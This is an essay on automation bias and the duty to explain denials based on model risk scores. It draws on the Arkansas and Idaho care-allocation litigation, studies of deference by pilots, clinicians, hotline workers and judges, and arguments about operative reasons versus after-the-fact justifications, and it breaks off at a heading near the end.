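# Automation bias and the duty to give reasons for a denial based on a model's score

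## What does it mean to explain a denial that a model recommended?

Lenders, benefits agencies and health insurers often consult a risk score when they make a decision about a person. A statistical model produces this number or band to estimate how likely someone is, for example, to default on a loan, commit fraud or need care. Banks have used such scores for decades, and governments are extending the practice. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes US states that are bringing AI into food assistance, Medicaid (public health cover for people on low incomes) and unemployment claims, partly because federal rules will soon require them to check eligibility more often.

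The law in many places imposes a duty to give reasons, which is an obligation to tell people why they were refused. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused loan applicant to an explanation. Datta, in *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?*, points out that such an explanation can teach people how to repair damaged credit, and that lenders had little trouble providing one when humans made the decisions.

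Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, so that people miss its errors or act on them. The idea comes from research on cockpit crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the usual definition to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the machine's answer instead of looking for themselves, though researchers disagree about how often officials do this.

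An operative reason is the consideration that produced a decision, rather than one supplied afterwards. If a manager turns down a candidate because of a bad reference but writes that the job needed more experience, the written reason may be a good one, but the operative reason is the bad reference.

### A refused loan and a cut in care

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer asks a loan officer at a bank branch for a car loan. The officer types in the customer's income, rent, employer and existing debts, and the bank's software adds her repayment history from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records. A model, which the bank may have bought from a vendor, uses this information to estimate the chance that she will default, say 12 per cent.

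The estimate leads to a decision only once the bank sets a threshold. Suppose the bank earns 100 on a loan that a customer repays and loses 900 on one that she doesn't. If her chance of default is *p*, the bank expects to gain 100(1 − *p*) and lose 900*p*, so it breaks even at *p* = 0.10. It therefore refuses everyone above 10 per cent, including a customer at 12 per cent. A competitor that loses only 600 on a default would break even at about 14 per cent and would lend to her, with the same model and the same score. Real cut-offs involve more than this, but part of the reason for her refusal is still a fact about the bank's costs, not about her.

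The officer may see only a colour. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found in a project on lending that credit checks often use a traffic light. Green means a positive decision and red a rejection. Yellow means that the recommendation is unclear, and front-desk staff then forward the case to the bank's risk analysts. The same staff advise applicants and help them avoid mistakes in the form, so they may know quite a lot about them.

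The officer knows the inputs, having typed in many of them, and knows that the result was red. The model's developer knows its structure and how well it predicted outcomes for past borrowers, but knows nothing about this customer. The risk department knows where the cut-off is and why. The customer knows her own circumstances, including those the form doesn't cover. The letter sent to her in the bank's name has to give reasons for the denial.

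The other case is a benefits caseworker who cuts a disabled man's home-care hours after an assessment tool puts him in a lower tier. Arkansas actually did this to thousands of people from January 2016, and the lawsuits that followed revealed much of how the process worked. The caseworkers were nurses at the state's Department of Human Services, and the programme, ARChoices, paid for carers who help people wash, dress, eat and take their medicine.

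For about seventeen years, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a nurse assessed each person and set the hours by professional judgement. Under the new method the answers to a 286-question assessment went into a set of algorithms, the Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, which placed the person in one of 23 tiers. The department had attached a number of weekly hours to each tier, from 6 up to 81. A nurse who thought the tier wrong for a particular person had no discretion to change it. (A tier is a band that estimates need for care, so it counts as a risk score, and the boundaries between tiers, together with the table of hours, do the work that the cut-off does for the bank.)

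Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and says he needs help with every activity of life, had his hours cut from 56 a week to 32. According to the plaintiffs' own brief, which cited the department's data up to May 2016, 47 per cent of recipients had their hours cut and 43 per cent had them increased.

Legal Aid of Arkansas represented the recipients, so its fact sheet, *ARChoices*, is not a neutral source, but its claims are specific. It reports that the nurses did not know how the algorithm worked, and that the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of no one in the department who could. An outside vendor implemented the software, and a federal trial showed that its result for one client differed from the result the founder of the RUGs system reached for the same client. Even someone who had mastered the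 method on paper would therefore not have known what the deployed program was doing.

The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had made an inadvertent error in the algorithm, which advocates discovered only during litigation. The recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said the algorithm had left out conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The same report describes an assessor's error. The assessor marked a man with a double amputation as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. Understanding the algorithm would not have prevented this mistake, and the assessor was the person best placed to avoid it. A single point, such as one for a fever in the last three days, could make a large difference to a recipient's hours for the whole year.

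The recipient got a "Notice of Action" with a care plan and an 18-page assessment report. He could use the report to check whether the nurse had recorded his answers correctly. But checking the answers could not tell him why they put him in one tier rather than the next, or why that tier carried 32 hours. Legal Aid advised people whose notice did not explain this to tell the hearing officer, "I do not know what I must prove in order to keep my hours".

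### Where the score sits in the decision

The Arkansas nurse visited, asked the questions and recorded the answers, but she did not make the decision. Whether a decision-maker has any reasons to give depends partly on where the organisation puts the score in the decision process. Organisations do this in roughly three ways.

The score alone may decide the outcome. A bank that sends a refusal letter for every red light works this way, and in substance Arkansas did too, even though a nurse was present. The rules gave the nurses no say, so the problem was not automation bias, in which people trust a tool too much. The state was not entirely free to give them a say. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that the federal Medicaid agency approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that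 when Legal Aid argued in 2018 that nurses could go back to using their judgement, a federal official replied that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

In the most common picture of these systems, a person signs off on a recommendation based on a model's score. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. Automation bias can arise here because the employee is free to override the recommendation but may fail to do so. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Wagner and colleagues, who warn that people may "rubber stamp" what the algorithm prepared because they lack the "time, context or skills" to do better. He adds that people may also follow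 the computer's advice for a less innocent reason, to reduce their own responsibility.

The score may also be one item in a file, alongside the pay slips, a doctor's letter and interview notes. The analyst who receives a yellow case is in about this position if she reads the rest of the file, but that condition tends not to be met. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a system that supplies one accurate and relevant piece of information, which the official then treats as all or most of the matter, overlooking everything else. An outsider who opened the file would still find the pay slips but could not tell whether anyone had weighed them.

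A bank can vary how much a person is involved in each decision, depending on the colour the model assigns to the application. This matters legally because some rules apply only to decisions made without human involvement. The customer may see little difference, because the letter can look the same in every case.

### Why the person who signs may not know

People often call such a model a "black box" without specifying which of at least four kinds of ignorance they mean. The distinction matters to someone who has to give reasons for a denial, because a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

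Secrecy is the simplest problem to describe. Around 2011 Idaho introduced a formula for the care budgets of severely disabled people, and many budgets fell sharply, by as much as 42 per cent. When people asked how the state had calculated the new figure, it declined to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret. This account comes from *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a press report republished by IHPI, a University of Michigan institute. The state had built the tool in-house, so it could not cite a promise of secrecy to a vendor. Private developers make the trade-secret claim more often, and Axios notes that many of them treat the workings of their products as proprietary. The remedy is disclosure, through a purchasing contract, a statute or a court order. Arkansas has taken a step towards disclosure for a later assessment tool. A notice of changes to the Arkansas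 Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* adds sections on the tier logic for ARChoices.

Disclosure does not help much if nobody can understand what is disclosed. The lawyer Richard Eppink (2023), who litigated the Idaho case, told a US Senate committee that the disclosed system relied on corrupt data and inputs that the state had never validated, and that even its creators could not explain its results. The obstacle here is technical complexity (and, in Idaho, bad workmanship), and the remedy has to be a simpler model or some method of explaining a complicated one.

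Brant Fries, a Michigan professor who designs assessment systems of the kind Arkansas used, accepts in the report that IHPI republished that most people could not easily understand the algorithm, but he doesn't see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he says. He thinks a formula that captures more detail will serve the public better, and that at some point people have to trust that its builders were competent. Eppink answers that a system is not doing its job if it is too complex to explain to the people it affects. Fries has a point about accuracy, but his comparison is weak because the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while a man with a new allocation of 32 hours has no such way to check whether the number is right. Fries also recommends leaving humans some room to adjust the results, and says Arkansas ignored his advice on how to introduce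 the system.

From the outside, an algorithm that staff haven't been trained to explain looks like one that is too complex to explain. De Liban told Axios that the department had "nobody on staff who could explain" the algorithm's mechanics until more than a year and a half into using it. He says he eventually worked it out on his own. If a lawyer on the other side could do that, the department's staff could have learned it too. Documentation, training and one competent employee would have helped a great deal.

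Idaho's appeals suggest that they would not have been enough. Eppink says the people who heard those appeals took the position that "It's beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result." Training can give these people the expertise, but the rules would have to change before they had the authority to question a result.

Whether a model is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and what they can see. A very simple credit scorecard might have five lines, adding points for years in the same job and subtracting them for each missed payment, with a total that anyone could work out by hand. But if the loan officer's screen shows only "540: decline", he understands the decision no better than he would if it came from a neural network. The lender can fix this by redesigning the screen, without changing the model. Conversely, a developer with the code, training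 data and test results of a very complicated model can rerun it with one input changed and see how the score changes, which is far more than the officer can do with his scorecard.

None of these remedies would fix another problem in Arkansas. Legal Aid reports that the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set the hours for each tier. Full disclosure, a simple algorithm, trained nurses and an informative screen would together have shown a recipient exactly how he was placed in his tier, but no one could have produced the data behind the 32 hours assigned to it.

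The duty to give reasons falls on the organisation, and in practice often on the person who signs, but the reasons for a refusal may lie in the weights of a model, in a cut-off that the risk department chose or in a table of hours. If a loan officer refused a customer because the light was red, "the light was red" is true but tells her almost nothing. If he gives a more useful reason, such as that she has too much debt, he has either got it from someone who knows what the model computed, judged it for himself from the file, or guessed. The letter would read the same in all three cases, so the customer could not tell from it whether she had been given the actual reason for the refusal.

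## How far do people defer to risk scores?

A loan officer who refuses a customer when the model shows a red light may have read her file and agreed with the model, or he may have looked only at the light. Studies in flight simulators, hospitals, courts and a child-welfare office have examined how often people follow a machine without looking further. Students in a simulator followed wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. Experienced officials doing their own jobs have mostly deferred less, but they too failed to correct many wrong scores, and they had advantages that others, such as the Arkansas nurses, lacked.

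### Experiments in simulated cockpits

The psychologists who first studied automation bias in pilots distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong automated recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Either can lead to a wrongful denial, depending on what the system is for. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops a claimant's payments because a fraud score wrongly marked him as suspicious. She makes an error of omission if she gives someone with heavy care needs few hours of care because a tool that should have flagged him did not.

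Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment on how people respond when a computer aid gives no prompt or a wrong one. Eighty undergraduates sat at a simple flight simulator. Each used a joystick to keep two symbols aligned, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. The eight trials included 100 events that required a button press. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenter told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong prompt for six others.

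Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 per cent. So people can know that a system makes mistakes and still not consider that a particular instruction might be one.

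In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with an automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against about 84 for students without it. The aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. The claim in the published abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it is true of those twelve events, but not of the full set. A lender that counts only its total errors would want such an aid, even though some customers would suffer errors that an unaided officer would not have made.

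Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but hadn't followed it, which is a reason to doubt that staff will check the file before accepting a score just because an office manual tells them to.

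In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the evidence on clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to clinicians. They found that most research shows better overall performance with such software, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician reaches the right answer alone, then switches to a wrong one on the software's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the studies in that review found rates between 6 and 11 per cent. The rate was about 7 per cent in its own experiment, in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate.

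This figure measures something different from the 65 per cent, so the two cannot be compared directly, even though this one looks far better. A negative consultation requires a correct first answer that the advice then overturns, and Skitka's students had not committed to any answer before the prompt appeared. A caseworker who looks at the score first may never form her own judgement, in which case her deference would not appear in a count of negative consultations.

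Medical training does not reliably protect people from wrong advice either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46. The results show specialists abandoning judgements of a kind that they usually get right. They do not predict how often radiologists go wrong in a clinic, because the experimenters simulated the product and chose its error rate.

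### What an agreement rate hides

A bank cannot easily plant errors in its own decisions to test its staff, but it can count how often they agree with the model. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 30. Twenty of her overrides correct a wrong denial, and the other ten reverse a sound one. She agrees with the model 97 per cent of the time, yet she approves 80 of the 100 wrong denials.

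The figure of 97 per cent does not prove either that the model is good or that the reviewer is lazy. Comparing her with three other imaginary reviewers who receive the same 1,000 recommendations helps to interpret it.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Agreement with the model | Wrong denials caught | Wrong denials that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| The reviewer in the example | 30 | 97% | 20 | 80 |
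| Overrides 100 cases at random | 100 | 90% | about 10 | about 90 |
| Spots every error | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0 |

The perfect reviewer and the one who picks cases at random have the same agreement rate. The reviewer in the example missed 80 errors, but she overrode 20 per cent of the wrong recommendations and only about 1 per cent of the right ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. She doesn't override often enough. Judging reviewers this way requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and a bank that refuses a customer never finds out whether the customer would have repaid.

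If the reviewer writes down her own estimate before she sees the model's, an observer can measure something more useful. Psychologists call it the weight of advice. With *I* for the initial estimate, *A* for the advice and *F* for the final estimate, it is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

Deference can be scored by how far people move from their own estimate towards the advice they are given, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people given outside advice scored about 0.3 on average, and a study in which general practitioners scored about 0.54 when given an AI system's estimates of cancer risk. Moving halfway is usually sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate.

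A risk score can decide a case even when the officer gives it a sensible weight. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 10 per cent. An officer reads a customer's file and estimates her chance at 6 per cent, the model's estimate is 16 per cent, and he averages the two to get 11. He has given the model no more weight than his own view, yet he refuses a customer he would otherwise have lent to. If she asks why, he can't explain the refusal by anything he saw in her file.

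### Call screeners, judges and admissions officers

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how officials respond to wrong scores at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the county's child-welfare hotline, where staff decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from the county's administrative records. If the score for the risk of a child being placed in care outside the home was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

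For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were close to the correct value. The researchers later recalculated the scores, so for each case they knew both the score the worker saw and the correct one.

The workers responded to the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory on screen, but 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. De-Arteaga and her co-authors take this as evidence that people can recognise and correct a machine's errors, and they are right that workers who obeyed blindly would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Still, the gap is nine percentage points, and the workers investigated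 more than half of the mislabelled cases. Some of those cases may have warranted an investigation anyway because of what the caller had said.

The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions seem well founded, because social workers who visited the families opened a case or provided services more often where the displayed score was too low. The researchers saw no clear correction of scores that were too high, except in the top band.

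When a bank or benefits office refuses someone, the harmful mistake is usually a risk score that is too high, which is the kind these hotline workers corrected less. But the same pattern may not hold in banks and benefits offices. Missing a child in danger is much worse than sending an unnecessary visitor, which may make hotline workers more alert to scores that are too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland in which judges instead tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations and, for violent offences, to follow mistakenly lenient ones.

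The hotline workers were also well placed to disagree with the score. They could open the original records, including the child-welfare history that the faulty queries had dropped, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. The researchers think both facts mattered, but they could not test this because they could not vary either one. They ask whether staff who joined after the tool arrived, and had never read the records without it, would do as well. The Arkansas nurses had similar experience to the longer-serving hotline workers, but the rules gave them no authority to use it.

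A randomised experiment can separate the influence of a score from the merits of the case. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran one in the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different past data. Both models scored each of 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The two scores differed for 73 per cent of applicants. If officers deferred to the score, applicants randomly assigned the higher of their two scores should have been more likely to get in.

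Showing admissions officers the more favourable score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, an effect the researchers could not distinguish from zero (*p* = 0.21). Admission rates still rose steadily with the displayed score. This is more likely because good school records and strong applications lead to both high scores and admission than because the officers followed the scores. A bank's 97 per cent agreement with its model's scores could arise in the same way.

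The experiment does not rule out a modest influence. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the data are compatible with a true effect of about one point. An effect of that size would matter to the applicants on whom the models disagreed, because officers admitted only about 4 per cent of them. A 6 out of 10 on the corner of an admissions file is also a much weaker signal than a red light at a bank branch. The scores helped officers decide which files to read early or look at twice, but no applicant passed or failed on a score, and officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider.

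Judges defer to risk scores only partly. Lee and colleagues summarise work by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where judges began to see risk scores when they sentenced people for felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but the judges were lenient with young defendants whose scores were high, and over time they used the scores less. In a randomised trial of a different tool, which scores defendants before trial, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

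Experienced officials in these settings rarely behaved like the students in the simulator. However, none of them was refusing a loan or cutting someone's care. The hotline workers, the only group whose software attached a firm instruction to the score, still followed most of the mistaken instructions.

### Selective adherence and distrust of algorithms

People may also show selective adherence, following a score when it fits what they already believe about the person or group and discounting it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both this and ordinary automation bias in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants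 were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias.

This result means only that people did not trust advice more because it came from a machine. They could still have trusted both advisers too much. An official who denies someone on an expert's advice, without looking at the evidence, has no more reasons of her own than one who relies on a score.

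The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this finding and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, and again it made no significant difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. A third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that the Dutch authorities had used in childcare benefits. It did not find this selective adherence, and the paper suggests that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the result could also be a failure to replicate the effect among civil servants, the group most relevant here.

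There is some evidence from real decisions that people override risk scores differently by race. Lee and colleagues describe research by Albright on a bail reform in Kentucky, which set a default decision according to the defendant's risk score. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. These overrides, which usually count as signs of independent judgement, contributed to racial disparity. De-Arteaga and colleagues, however, found no comparable racial difference in how hotline workers treated the mandatory cases.

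Some people distrust algorithms altogether. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a model's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the available human. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment on this in which people predicted how students would perform on an MBA course. Other experiments found that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control over the result. By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

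De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results. They point out that most research on automation bias has used diagnostic tasks, such as deciding whether an engine is on fire, where a person could in principle find the answer. Most research on algorithm aversion has used forecasts, where everyone is bound to be wrong some of the time. A credit score is a forecast, so on this account one might expect loan officers to be too sceptical of it.

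A later survey contains contrary evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared experiments in which people worked with AI recommendations. Nine, most of which used forecasting tasks, found automation bias, and four did not. The main difference was in who took part. Five of the nine had recruited crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had used experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also used experts on their own kind of task, but found much weaker evidence of bias.

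Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias reported in the literature comes from participants who had no incentive to examine the recommendations carefully. This explanation fits the admissions officers and, to a lesser extent, the hotline workers, but it fits Dratsch's radiologists poorly because they were experts reading mammograms. The few experiments the survey compares also differ in many other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of expertise. It is also unclear whether the bank's front-desk employee counts as an expert, since he may know a lot about his customers without ever having had to estimate anyone's chance of default.

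### Why people defer

Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it makes several different mechanisms sound like one failing, and so encourages employers to offer training when the cause may lie elsewhere. Researchers most often mention workload, the time and effort of checking, and the fear of blame, but the evidence for them is uneven.

There is fairly good evidence that workload increases deference. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the pathologists' estimates and found that they relied more on the AI under the limit. The pathologists did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they went wrong they ended up further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues also note that other experiments on time pressure have given mixed results, with people relying less on automation in some of them. Complexity seems to increase deference too. Ziadeh and Knoche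 cite experiments in which people depended more on AI as the number of variables grew. The researchers who ran those experiments counted twelve variables as highly complex, while the Arkansas assessment had 286 questions.

A lighter workload can't fully explain why people defer to the aid. In Skitka's study, students with and without the aid found the task equally difficult and said they had put in equal effort.

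The more accurate a model is, the more time a reviewer spends checking files for each error she finds. If she needs ten minutes to examine a file properly, and she catches all 100 wrong recommendations in a set of 1,000, she spends an hour and forty minutes per error. If the developer improves the model so that only ten are wrong, she spends almost seventeen hours per error. This makes it easier for her or her manager to decide that checking is a waste of time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on medical AI, similarly says that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift.

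Skitka's result also shows the limits of this explanation. Her students followed most of the wrong prompts even though they could check each one by glancing at a gauge on the same screen. A loan officer has a much harder check to make. He can confirm the income a customer put on the form, but he can't look up whether her chance of default is really 12 per cent. The hotline workers could at least compare the score with the records, which may be why they did better when the score had left something out.

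The idea that people defer to avoid blame is the most intuitive of the three and has the least direct evidence. A loan officer who approves a loan against the model's advice has to explain himself if it goes bad, while one who follows the advice can point to the model. Allegheny County formalised this burden by requiring a supervisor to approve certain overrides, and workers investigated more of the highest-risk cases once the requirement was in force. But the county introduced the score and the requirement together, so nobody can say which changed the workers' behaviour. Managers can also discourage disagreement with the model by setting productivity targets.

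In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both omission and commission. The correlation with errors of commission was 0.66, which is strong for a questionnaire. But the students answered after the flights and may have been describing what they had just done, so the correlation doesn't establish that shedding responsibility caused the errors. In a later experiment, errors were no rarer when students flew in pairs and shared the duty to watch the instruments.

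If people defer because they do not feel responsible, making them accountable might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, cites a finding from flight-simulator research that people show less automation bias when they are responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had tried to make them feel accountable. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

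Mosier and colleagues also asked the pilots to describe how they had reached their decisions. The pilots were likely to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot's explanation, apparently given in good faith, could therefore include evidence that never existed.

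## Why does deference leave a decision-maker without reasons to give?

A loan officer who deferred to the model can truthfully tell a customer that he refused her because the model's light was red. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what she needs the reasons for.

### What reasons are for

A refused customer may want to know whether the bank made a mistake. If she learns that it counted a debt she paid off last year, she can ask it to look again. If there was no mistake, she may want to know what to change before she applies elsewhere. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, calls the ability to do this "informed self-advocacy". It covers holding decision-makers to account for errors and unfairness, planning how to meet their rules, and having some say in those rules. Vredenburgh thinks people have a strong claim to it against institutions they can't realistically avoid, including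 private ones that control important goods.

One of her examples is a pilot programme in Indiana that automated welfare eligibility decisions. People received denial notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the ground. State senator Vi Simpson said that in the old days they could have called their caseworker and found out which paper or signature was missing. The notices gave a reason, but it was too vague to act on.

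The duty to give reasons also affects the decision-maker before any letter goes out. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, cite an English case in which Lord Justice Henry said that having to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and makes a decision more likely to rest on the evidence. An officer who has to write down why he is refusing someone may discover that he doesn't know why. The duty only helps in this way if he looks for his reasons before he decides.

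Sarid and Ben-Zvi put most weight on respect. They imagine an official who denies a claim for benefits and, when the claimant asks why, describes only how she got her post, which laws gave her the power to decide and how carefully she avoids bias. Her answer may be true and even reassuring, but it is not about the claimant. In their view, she has not treated him as a rational person who can understand and judge what the state does to him. On this view, she owes him an explanation even if he cannot appeal and could change nothing. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that explanation also serves a public purpose, because people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it.

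A sentence that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. "You would have got the loan if you had owed 2,000 less" helps a customer plan, but it does not show her whether the bank was right to count the debt against her.

### Cause, explanation and justification

Suppose the officer types the customer's rent as 1,900 a month instead of 900, and the model estimates her chance of default at 12 per cent rather than 8. The bank's limit is 10 per cent, so the bank refuses her. The typing error is a cause of the refusal, as are the model's arithmetic and the wiring of the officer's keyboard. An explanation gives the causes that help somebody understand what happened. "We had your rent as 1,900" is a good explanation, because the customer can correct the figure.

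It doesn't justify the refusal, though. A justification is a fact that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not anyone considered it. If the customer lost her job that morning and nobody at the bank knew, her unemployment would help justify the refusal but could not explain why the bank refused her.

An operative reason is one that the decision-maker took to count in favour of the decision and acted on. Sarid and Ben-Zvi use the philosophers' term, "motivating reason", and point out that such a reason can be mistaken. A woman who can't digest lactose may decline a slice of cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk. Her belief explains her refusal, although nothing about the cake justified it. Ideally, a refusal letter gives an operative reason that is also sound, and the customer can check whether it is.

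### The argument in steps

The case against signing a denial on the strength of a score runs as follows.

1. The duty to give reasons calls for the operative reason.
2. For a decision-maker who defers, the operative reason is the score.
3. "Your score was over the limit" does not tell the person what counted against them.
4. The person who signs cannot find out what lies behind the score.
5. The signer can therefore send only an uninformative letter or a rationalisation, which is a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

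A simple model might start every customer at a 5 per cent chance of default and add percentage points for anything that looks risky. One customer gets 6 points for her existing debts and 1 for having just changed jobs. Another has modest debts, which add nothing, but gets 7 points for missed payments. Both reach 12 per cent. If the officer writes only that their scores were too high, they get the same letter, even though the first could get under the limit by paying off half her debts, while the second may have to wait for the missed payments to drop off her record.

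If the officer tries to help by guessing at a reason, he may do harm. Suppose he tells the second customer that she has too much debt. She spends her savings on clearing it and applies again, and the bank refuses her again at 12 per cent. Vredenburgh argues that false explanations are generally useless or worse, because people change their behaviour and get no closer to what they want.

### Must the stated reason be the operative one?

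A bank might answer that the officer's thinking doesn't matter as long as the refusal was right. If the risk department looked at the second customer's file a week later and found that her income was below the bank's minimum for a car loan, that would be a sound reason to refuse her, and the bank could give it in the letter.

The trouble appears when she contests it. If income was the operative reason and she proves that the bank got her income wrong, the refusal has lost its basis and the bank has to think again. If the bank added the reason afterwards, she can disprove it completely and the light will still be red. (A decision may also have two reasons, either of which would have been enough. An honest letter would then give both.)

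The US Supreme Court took the stricter view in *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), which concerned a plan to put a citizenship question back into the census. Sarid and Ben-Zvi stress that the Court asked what had persuaded the Secretary of Commerce to add the question, rather than whether someone could make a good case for it, because the point of requiring an explanation is that agencies should "offer genuine justifications for important decisions". But courts look behind the official record only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, so an ordinary rationalisation will often survive.

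Vredenburgh doubts that people usually need the decision-maker's motivating reasons. She thinks they need to know the rule that the institution applies and why it considers the rule appropriate. Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so a seasonal worker appeared to have earned money in months when she had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their own cases without knowing any more about how the government had made its decisions. She adds that American discrimination law often relies on statistical patterns in hiring because an employer's motives in a single case are hard to establish.

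This is a good objection to asking what an official was thinking, but a weaker one to asking what produced the decision. The Australian disclosure worked because it described the averaging method that had generated the debts. Describing a more respectable method that the government had not used would have helped nobody. So the duty to give reasons is better understood as a duty to disclose whatever actually decided the case, which may be a rule or a calculation rather than a thought.

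A justification found after a decision can still become the actual reason for the outcome if someone decides the case again. Suppose an analyst reopens the second customer's file, considers her income, and would lend to her if it were high enough. Her low income is then the real reason for the new refusal, but the bank cannot honestly give it as the reason for the original one.

### Is a good score reason enough?

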